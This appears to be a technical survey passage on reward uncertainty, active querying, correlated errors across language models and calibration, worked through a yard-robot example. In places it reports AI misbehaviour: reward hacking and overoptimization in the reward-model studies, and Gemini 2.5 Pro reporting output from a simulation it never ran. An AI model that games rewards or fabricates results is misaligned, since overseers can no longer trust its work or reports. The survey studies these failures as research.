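A robot can also carry out a task and ask whether it did so acceptably. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) did this in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, with a belief over temporal logic formulas instead of reward programs. The robot first learns from two demonstrations. It then performs the run whose probability of being acceptable is closest to one half, and the teacher accepts or rejects it.

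In one example, a rule with probability 0.7 requires a bowl on the table, and a rule with probability 0.3 requires a plate there before the bowl. Both forbid placing the fork. Placing the plate and then the bowl would satisfy both rules, and placing the fork would break both, so asking the user about either run would not help distinguish the rules. Asking about a run that places only the bowl would, because it satisfies the first rule and breaks the second.

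In simulations, this method brought the robot's beliefs closer to the true rule than random runs or additional demonstrations did. Additional demonstrations made the robot about as confident but less accurate, perhaps because repeated examples favoured rules that were too strict. Shah and colleagues then had 27 people teach a real robot to set a table, with two demonstrations and three questions each. The robot never set the table incorrectly in its test runs. Its most probable formula was exactly right for only 16 of the 27 people, so a robot can perform well before it has identified the precise rule.

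Having the robot physically perform the query is reasonable with plates, but risky in the yard. The discussion of cautious planning used three candidate rules: deliver the crate (probability 0.8), deliver it without touching concrete (0.1), and deliver it without touching grass (0.1). Plans A and B are each acceptable with probability 0.9, while a route across both surfaces is acceptable with probability 0.8. Because 0.8 is closer to one half, the robot would choose the route across both surfaces as its query. It should show the user a simulation of that route, since performing it would mean driving over the grass and through the wet concrete.

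### Using code to find the disagreement

Reward programs have an advantage over goals in ordinary language, because a computer can run two of them and search for a case where they disagree. *BACE* (2026) does this for general code. When two candidate programs have behaved identically on every test, a language model uses the tests that both pass to write a script that generates new inputs. The system then runs both programs on these inputs and records any that produce different outputs.

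For reward programs, the search could work as follows:

1. Generate simulated yards, including some with surfaces the instruction does not mention.
2. Find the best route in each yard under each program.
3. Keep the yards where the two programs choose different routes.
4. Calculate how much return each program's route would lose if the other program were right.
5. Show the user the two routes in a yard where a mistake would be costly, and ask which is better.

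Comparing the routes that programs choose, rather than their raw returns, avoids flagging a disagreement between programs that differ only in scale. In the original yard, R1 chooses Plan A and R2 chooses Plan B. Plan A scores 17 less than Plan B under R2, while Plan B scores only 3 less than Plan A under R1. The user can compare the routes without reading either program. This helps because users struggle to understand generated code unless they can run or debug it, as *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) notes. The methods in that paper and in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) generate tests, use the user's feedback on them to clarify the intent, and discard programs that fail.

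A single case may not show which general rule the user wants. R2 applies its large penalty to every surface except path and grass, so it would agree with a program that applies the penalty only to wet concrete until the robot reached some gravel. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) has users choose between descriptions of general behaviour instead of giving the right output for one input, and reports that both the users' answers and the programs were more accurate. The yard robot could similarly ask whether to avoid all unfamiliar surfaces, only wet concrete, or neither.

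A system can also use old answers to screen new programs. In the Gran Turismo work, Ma and colleagues checked how well each new reward program agreed with the preferences collected so far, and trained agents only on those that agreed most. If none of those preferences involved concrete, R1 and R2 would score equally well on this check.

### Goals that are not on the list

An assistance game is a model in which a person and an agent share a reward that only the person knows. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an "open-universe" version, where the possible goals can change in number and content during a conversation. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12, and later add "no dairy".

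The GOOD system uses a language model to propose sets of goals, written as sentences, and remove those that no longer fit. One version then compares the sets in pairs and uses the wins and losses as evidence of how likely each set is. It bases its next action on sets with a high, stable win rate and can raise the others in conversation. In tests on shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that tracked no explicit goals, at a slightly higher cost. Language models simulated the users and judged the results.

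A separate test on 30 multiple-choice questions isolated the ranking step. When the list of candidates included the correct answer, pairwise ranking found it every time, while asking the model directly found it 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise ranking was right only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods, because ranking cannot select a correct answer that is missing from the list.

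In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models could identify unstated goals in 500 planning problems. The goals were logical statements, such as "block 5 is on block 1". Each model saw an incomplete list of goals and the plan that a user expected the robot to follow. The user had some mistaken beliefs. None of the models asked a question without being told to.

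Letting the models ask the user questions had mixed effects. Gemma-4-26B's rate of naming exactly the right goals on block-stacking problems rose from 13% to 42% with one prompt and from 11% to 47% with another. Qwen3.5-27B's rate on planetary-rover problems fell from 52% to 37% and from 43% to 32%. After asking, both models more often added goals the user did not have.

Another language model played the user, and it sometimes gave false answers, such as that the incomplete list was complete, even though it had the full list of goals. All the models were small or medium-sized and had downloadable weights, so the strongest current models may ask better questions and make better use of the answers.

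### Whether choosing questions beats asking at random

Careful selection does not always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection of answer pairs in online preference training. In this training, a language model generates pairs of answers, a judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like it. The active method picked the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model.

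Active selection barely improved how often judges preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs provided plenty of useful information because the models had already learned so much and their answers were so varied. Active selection did keep some of the weakest model's training runs from collapsing. The experiments tested one active method on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

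This result probably doesn't carry over to a few reward programs with a rare but costly disagreement. In preference training, almost any pair gives the model some useful information, but for the yard robot, only cases that involve concrete can separate R1 from R2. If one simulated yard in a hundred has wet concrete, a random sample of 20 yards will include none 82% of the time. The calculation also takes little compute, since three programs and four plans require only 12 returns. The active method in the null result also did not estimate how much an answer would improve a later decision.

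The finding is still a good reason to compare any selection method with random questions. If the candidate programs disagree in most yards, asking about a random yard may work just as well. Strong prior knowledge can also leave the robot with little to ask about, but so would a language model that confidently overlooks concrete.

### When the answer is wrong

Suppose the user answers the question about concrete wrongly one time in ten, and the robot allows for this. With equal weights, a yes raises the probability of R2 to only 82%. R3's remaining 9% is enough to make the robot take the path instead of crossing the grass. The value of the question falls from 3 to 1.87, so it is no longer worth asking if the penalty for asking is 2. A robot that assumed perfect answers would still ask, and after a mistaken no it would drive through the concrete.

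Users can also give an honest answer without foreseeing the consequences. On a map, Plan A looks like a short route over a gray square, and a user might approve it without realizing that the square is wet concrete. The robot would then treat a misunderstanding as evidence that tracks in the concrete are acceptable. It would be better to show the user a picture of the slab after the robot has crossed it. Asking again with the same map would not help much, because the user would probably misread it again.

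## Whether the resulting caution is calibrated

Cautious planning and well-chosen questions both depend on the candidate programs and their weights. If those misrepresent what users want, a robot can apply the rules for caution correctly and still avoid the wrong things. Checking for this requires comparing what the robot avoids with what its users would have minded.

### What a test would measure

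A proper test needs an intended objective that the researchers know and the reward generator does not. It could run as follows:

1. A researcher writes the intended objective as a program, R*.
2. A person who has studied R* writes an instruction. The language model receives the instruction but not R*.
3. The system generates candidate programs, weights them and plans in new environments, which played no part in the prompt or in tuning the planner.
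4. The researcher scores the robot's behaviour with R*.

Coverage is the share of tasks in which at least one candidate agrees with R* about the available plans. A violation is a task in which the robot does something that R* heavily penalizes. A needless refusal is a task in which the robot avoids or asks about a plan that does well under R*. Lost return is the difference in return under R* between the best plan and the one the robot chose. A low violation rate means little without the other measures, because a robot that never moves has no violations.

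Suppose 1,000 people give the yard instruction, and 800 of them mean R1, 100 mean R2 and 100 mean R3. For each person, a language model writes ten programs. Each program has an 80% chance of being like R1, a 10% chance of being like R2 and a 10% chance of being like R3. These chances are the same for everyone because everyone gives the same instruction. The robot then chooses the plan whose lowest reward across the ten programs is highest.

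| Programs in the batch | Errands | Plan chosen | Violations | Mean return under R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None like R2 | 349 | A: wet concrete | 35 | 4.0 |
| At least one like R2, none like R3 | 241 | B: grass | 24 | 1.2 |
| At least one like each | 410 | C: path | 0 | 2.0 |

The robot damages something its user cares about on 59 errands. Each time, no program in the batch penalized the plan, so the robot estimated the risk as zero. It also takes the path on 369 errands where the shortcut across the concrete would have been fine. Its mean return is 2.5, compared with 5.7 for a robot that knew each user's intent.

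Overall coverage is as high as 93% only because most users mean R1. It is 65% for those who mean R2 or R3, so a test should report coverage separately for unusual objectives. The test also needs many trials, since a robot must complete about 300 errands without a violation before a tester can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below 1%.

None of the systems described so far has been tested this way from end to end. URDP and CoUR train on one final program, and Brown and colleagues evaluated BROIL on the posterior it had optimized against. Someone may have run the full test elsewhere. The evidence below comes from experiments on separate steps, from the errors in the samples to the effect of caution on behaviour.

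### When every program misses the same thing

If each sample has a 10% chance of resembling R2, the engineer's batch of ten has a 35% chance of containing no such program. If the chance per sample is 1%, that rises to 90%. To have a 95% chance of getting at least one such program, the engineer would need 29 samples in the first case and 299 in the second.

Suppose a batch contains nine programs like R1 and one like R3. They disagree about the grass, but all ten give Plan A a return of 6, so the standard deviation for that plan is zero. Its mean, worst case and CVaR are all 6, and every cautious rule sends the robot through the wet concrete. For the same reason, asking about the concrete has no value.

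These figures optimistically assume that samples are independent. Suppose the language model never writes a concrete penalty for half of the possible wordings of the instruction, and writes one 20% of the time for the other half. The average is still 10%, but ten samples from one randomly chosen wording all miss R2 55% of the time. Taking more samples of the same wording cannot bring that figure below 50%.

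### Shared errors between language models

Sampling from several models helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models make the same mistake on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

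A hiring simulation in the same paper closely resembles the problem of the missing hypothesis, because a reading of the yard instruction that every model overlooks is like an applicant whom no firm interviews. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none, partly because some firms drew the same model.

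Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how little a large sample can add. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its extra error on this question + variation between samples.

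Averaging many answers shrinks only the last part. For the median model, the question-specific part accounted for 90.6% of the variance in errors. If ρ is this share, N answers carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.906, thirty answers are worth 1.1. When the answers come from different models, the correlation is 0.59 and thirty are worth 1.65.

Teams of thirty samples from the same model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the samples had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. A planner that used the spread as its measure of uncertainty would have become far more confident with almost no improvement in accuracy.

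Most of these models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and Fortuna and Bertalanič turned off the models' reasoning modes. Stronger models would make smaller errors, but the leaderboard results suggest that their remaining errors would be more alike.

### Confidence in code and confidence in intent

Identical mistakes are also common in generated programs. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, had two small models each write six programs for easy programming-contest problems. Among problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, five or more had the same wrong behaviour in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three of the six programs came from each model, this happened in 6% of cases.

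Wei and colleagues group programs from two models by behaviour and compute the entropy of the combined batch. They accept the most common behaviour only if the entropy is below a threshold. With the threshold set to let through 5% of wrong answers, the method accepted 40% of correct answers when all 12 programs came from Qwen3-8B, and 72% when six came from Qwen3-8B and six from GLM4-9B. Pairing gpt-oss-120B with a smaller model from the same family did not improve how well entropy tracked correctness.

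In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores are calibrated. Five models wrote one main answer and ten further samples for each of 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. Another language model judged which programs would behave alike, and the researchers converted the entropy of the resulting groups into a confidence between 0 and 1.

They report AUROC and expected calibration error. AUROC is the probability that a correct program gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sorted programs into bands by confidence, measured the gap between each band's average confidence and its share of correct programs, and averaged the gaps.

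| Language | AUROC of functional entropy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Java | 0.63 to 0.70 | 0.16 to 0.22 |
| SQL | 0.67 to 0.84 | 0.07 to 0.19 |

The ranges cover the five models, which were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. A calibration error of 0.04 means a confidence of 80% is typically off by a few percentage points, which is good for an unadjusted score. The Java results are much weaker, so good calibration in one language doesn't guarantee it in another.

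The judge sometimes grouped programs incorrectly. When Bouchard and colleagues ran the programs, more than 93% of the groups with several members were consistent. But the judge also separated programs that behaved alike, which affected 10% to 18% of responses in Python and possibly as many as 45% in SQL. These wrong separations make the score too cautious, whereas wrongly merging two programs would make it too confident.

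Whether code is correct is a different question from whether it captures the intended objective. Bouchard and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes the tests or matches the output of a reference query. Wei and colleagues exclude problems with several functionally different correct solutions, the kind of problem an ambiguous instruction poses.

If all ten yard programs behave like R1, a confidence of 100% may be justified for the code, since each program implements a fair reading of the instruction without bugs. But 20% of the 1,000 users above meant R2 or R3. To calibrate the score for intent, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with each user's R* in place of the unit tests.

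### Posteriors stated by language models

A system could also ask a language model directly how probable each reading is. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests whether models can update such probabilities correctly. Its ProteinWorld task has eight fictional protein classes and six possible experiments. The model receives the prior, how hidden attributes are distributed in each class, how each experiment's result depends on those attributes, and the results so far. It must work out how probable each result is under each class and then state a posterior, which the researchers compare with the exact answer.

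Without reasoning, all five models tested ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian learner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior. Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal learner throughout.

A harder version had no simple formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported output from a simulation it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal learner.

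Filbry and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent. If a model gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 60% and 50%, someone who sold bets on both at those odds would profit whatever happened. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the 30 scenarios produced such inconsistencies for almost every model and type of question. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the share was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 for Gemma. An engineer should therefore ask about R1, R2 and R3 in the same conversation.

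These results suggest that current models can do the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, especially with code. The planner could do the same arithmetic for three programs. The harder parts are choosing the prior, modelling what a user's silence means and listing the right candidates. ProteinWorld supplies the equivalent of all three, and the true class is always among the eight listed. In a separate game of 20 Questions, the model revised its own list of animals, but the researchers judged its posterior against its own likelihoods, which measures consistency rather than calibration.

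### Why optimization finds shared errors

A program's score for a plan can be written as a sum:

score = true return + error shared by all candidates + that program's own error.

Averaging over programs reduces their individual errors, and taking the minimum guards against a program that scores a plan too high. Neither affects an error that all the programs share. The planner then searches for the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highest because it is good or because it has a drawback that every program leaves out.

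In the yard, a robot that picked one of the four plans at random would cross the concrete a quarter of the time. A robot that optimizes R1 and R3 always crosses it, because the shortcut scores highest exactly when the reward function doesn't penalize the damage.

When a planner searches more plans, the one it selects tends to have a larger error shared by all the candidate reward programs. Suppose that true return and this shared error vary independently across plans, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the programs have no other errors. The best-scoring plan out of ten has an average shared error of about 1.1, and the best out of a thousand has about 2.3, yet the programs agree perfectly in both cases. A calibration test on randomly chosen plans would therefore underestimate the errors in the plans a robot selects, so the test must include the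 planner.

### Ensembles of learned reward models

Learned reward models are the best-tested comparison. Researchers train these neural networks to score a language model's answers, using pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. If a language model then optimizes the score too strongly, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, a problem called overoptimization.

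Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether using several reward models prevents overoptimization. They treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true objective and used it to label pairs of answers. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same labels, each with a different random seed. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among human raters.

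They compared the average of the five scores with two cautious rules, the lowest score and the average minus a multiple of the variance. They optimized in two ways, best-of-n sampling and PPO. Best-of-n sampling generates up to 12,500 answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest score, while PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model itself.

With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but the plain average caused it when the labels were noisy. All three ensemble methods reached a higher final true score than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

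With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance fell considerably.

According to Coste and colleagues, the worst-case rule works as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. A batch of yard programs without R2 fails this condition on Plan A. Coste and colleagues' reward models also had the advantage of learning from tens of thousands of comparisons labelled by the true objective, whereas the generated programs are based on only one instruction.

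Later work has been more reserved. A 2024 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues is subtitled *Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares the uncertainty estimates themselves. It covers two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network, and a Bayesian estimate for the final layer. The researchers trained these on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs.

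No method was best in every case. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that keep the underlying network fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Every method had an expected calibration error below 0.1 on the two models whose calibration the paper shows in detail. Larger models brought only small gains, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

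Reward models trained on comparisons have an offset problem like that of reward programs. The training doesn't fix a model's zero point, so members of an ensemble can differ by a constant and appear to disagree. *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training objective that keeps the rewards centred on zero.

The paper also measures whether each model's upper and lower bounds contain the true preference rate. A model could score perfectly by always giving bounds of 0% and 100%, which would be useless, so the researchers also count how many confident predictions are right and how many are wrong. They did not use the uncertainty estimates to train a language model, so the paper does not show whether better estimates lead to safer behaviour.

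### A posterior over a language model's objective

*The Alignment Auditor* covers more of the process, since it starts with a known objective, infers a posterior and trains a new policy on the result. The researchers used a toxicity classifier as the true reward and trained language models of up to about a billion parameters to produce less toxic text. They then tried to recover the reward by comparing the models' answers from before and after training. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of features from the language model, with a Gaussian distribution over those weights.

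The data arrived in five rounds, and the posterior from each round became the prior for the next. For Llama-3.2-1B, the calibration and accuracy of predicted preferences improved over the rounds. The variance of the inferred reward also rose with distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This is encouraging for unfamiliar situations, such as a first encounter with wet concrete, as long as the features capture what is different about them.

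The researchers then trained the original model on the posterior's mean reward. When the posterior came from only one round of data, the model hacked the reward. It avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. With posteriors from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as in training on the true reward, and the text stayed fluent. The version published in 2026 reports that *The Alignment Auditor* also works for helpfulness.

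This experiment is a good test of reward inference but provides little evidence about cautious planning, because training on the mean discards the uncertainty. A CVaR planner using the first-round posterior might have avoided the hacking, but the experiment did not include one. The reward was also a learned linear function, not a program.

The researchers treat a narrowing posterior as evidence that ambiguity is falling. With a linear reward and this likelihood, however, new comparisons narrow the best-fitting Gaussian even if no linear reward matches the true one. In Mindermann and colleagues' experiments with nonlinear rewards, for example, the learner became confident but still planned poorly. Only a comparison with the known objective can show whether the posterior has narrowed around the truth.

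### Whether uncertainty limits the size of the error

Some methods assume a direct link between uncertainty and error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* makes the assumption explicit:

E[|proxy reward − true reward|] ≤ f(σₘ, σₕ).

Here σₘ is the disagreement among several estimates of an action's value, σₕ is the disagreement among people rating it, and f increases with both. The agent then divides an action's estimated value μ by a factor that grows with the disagreement:

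J = μ / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)].

Suppose only the yard programs' disagreement counts, with λα = 0.5. For the batch with eight programs like R1, one like R2 and one like R3, Plan A has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6, so its score is 4 / (1 + 3) = 1. Plan C still scores 2, so the robot takes the path. If R2 is missing, Plan A has a mean of 6 and no disagreement, so it scores 6 and the robot drives through the concrete.

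The assumption fails in that second case. The disagreement about Plan A is zero, but the error is 20 if the user meant R2, so the inequality holds only if f(0, 0) is at least 20. Since f only increases, the bound is then at least 20 for every plan, including the path, and no longer helps the robot tell safe plans from dangerous ones. The assumption is useful only if confident agreement implies a small error, and the evidence on shared errors includes many examples where it does not.

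The formula also makes bad plans look better as uncertainty grows, because discounting a negative value raises it. With equal weights on the three programs, Plan B has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 8.5, and discounting raises its score to −0.57. The paper's proof that uncertainty lowers the score applies only to positive values.

In the experiments, an agent moved around a small grid with a goal worth 10 and traps that gave a deceptive reward of 4. On the largest grid, the discounting agent visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, 93.6% less often than a standard agent, which visited them about 4,290 times.

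However, the experiment built in the link between disagreement and danger. Three simulated annotators rated the agent's actions. One gave stable ratings close to the truth, one found the traps moderately attractive, and one rated the traps highly variably, so the annotators disagreed most at the traps. If all three had found the traps equally attractive, σₕ would have been zero there. The experiment shows that an agent can use disagreement when it coincides with danger, but does not test how often the two coincide.

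A comparison of variants on a smaller grid is more informative. The standard agent made 16.2 trap visits, and an agent that measured both kinds of disagreement without acting on them made 13.5. Discounting by the agent's own disagreement reduced this to 4, and using both kinds reduced it to about zero. Measuring uncertainty did little until it affected the agent's choices, which is a fair criticism of systems that compute an uncertainty score and then train on one reward. The full method's true return was still −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard agent, so it avoided the traps without doing the task well.

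### Remedies for shared omissions

Using several language models is the remedy with the most evidence, although none of the evidence concerns intent. It helped Wei and colleagues detect wrong code, especially when the models came from different families. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of one model. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than the best single-model team. For the yard robot, a second model is most useful if it sometimes writes a concrete penalty when the first does not.

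A second model can also review the programs, but it may approve omissions it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers to grade other models and found that the grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same company. The grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

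Varying the prompts takes fewer resources. One prompt could ask for a reward program, and another could first ask what else in a working yard someone might not want a robot to drive over. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a team a different set of reasoning instructions and saw some improvement, but it was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several prompts. Raising the temperature changed team error by about 1% at most. Neither result shows how well a prompt that asks directly what was left out would work on an ambiguous instruction.

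An engineer can also reserve some probability for objectives that no program expresses. Suppose the batch contains only programs like R1 and R3, and the engineer gives probability ε to an unlisted objective that penalizes unfamiliar surfaces as heavily as R2 does. Plan A's mean is then 6 − 20ε, so a robot that maximizes the mean takes the path only if ε is above 20%. If the robot instead maximizes CVaR over the worst 20%, Plan A scores 6 − 100ε, and the robot takes the path once ε is above 4%.

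One way to choose ε is to use the Good–Turing estimate from 1953, which divides the number of groups that appear exactly once by the number of samples. In a batch with nine programs like R1 and one like R3, it gives a 10% chance that the next program will belong to an unseen group. This happens to equal the true probability of R2, and with this value a robot using CVaR would stay off the concrete.

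If all ten programs are like R1, though, the estimate is zero. The estimate also reflects what else the language model would write, which may differ from what else users mean. The engineer still has to decide how the unlisted objective scores each plan. If that objective treats every unfamiliar thing as a disaster, the robot becomes overcautious, as in worst-case planning. None of the experiments above tests such a reserve with generated reward programs.

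Recalibration uses tasks with known intent to correct the stated risks. If plans with a stated risk of 0% violate users' wishes 5% of the time, the robot can treat 0% as 5%. But with R2 missing from the batch, Plan A and Plan C both have a stated risk of 0%, so the correction raises both to 5% and leaves them tied. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar limit with numerical estimates, where a linear correction learned from questions with known answers removed the models' overall bias but not their errors on particular questions.

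To separate the two plans, the correction needs information beyond disagreement, such as whether a route crosses a surface that the instruction does not mention. In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, the penalty for departing from the original language model played a similar role, stopping overoptimization that the ensemble alone did not prevent. An engineer could fit such a correction on a few hundred simulated errands with known objectives, then test it on yards and users left out of the fitting. A correction learned on building sites, where wet concrete is common, might still be wrong in a garden, where the unmentioned surface is a newly planted flower bed.
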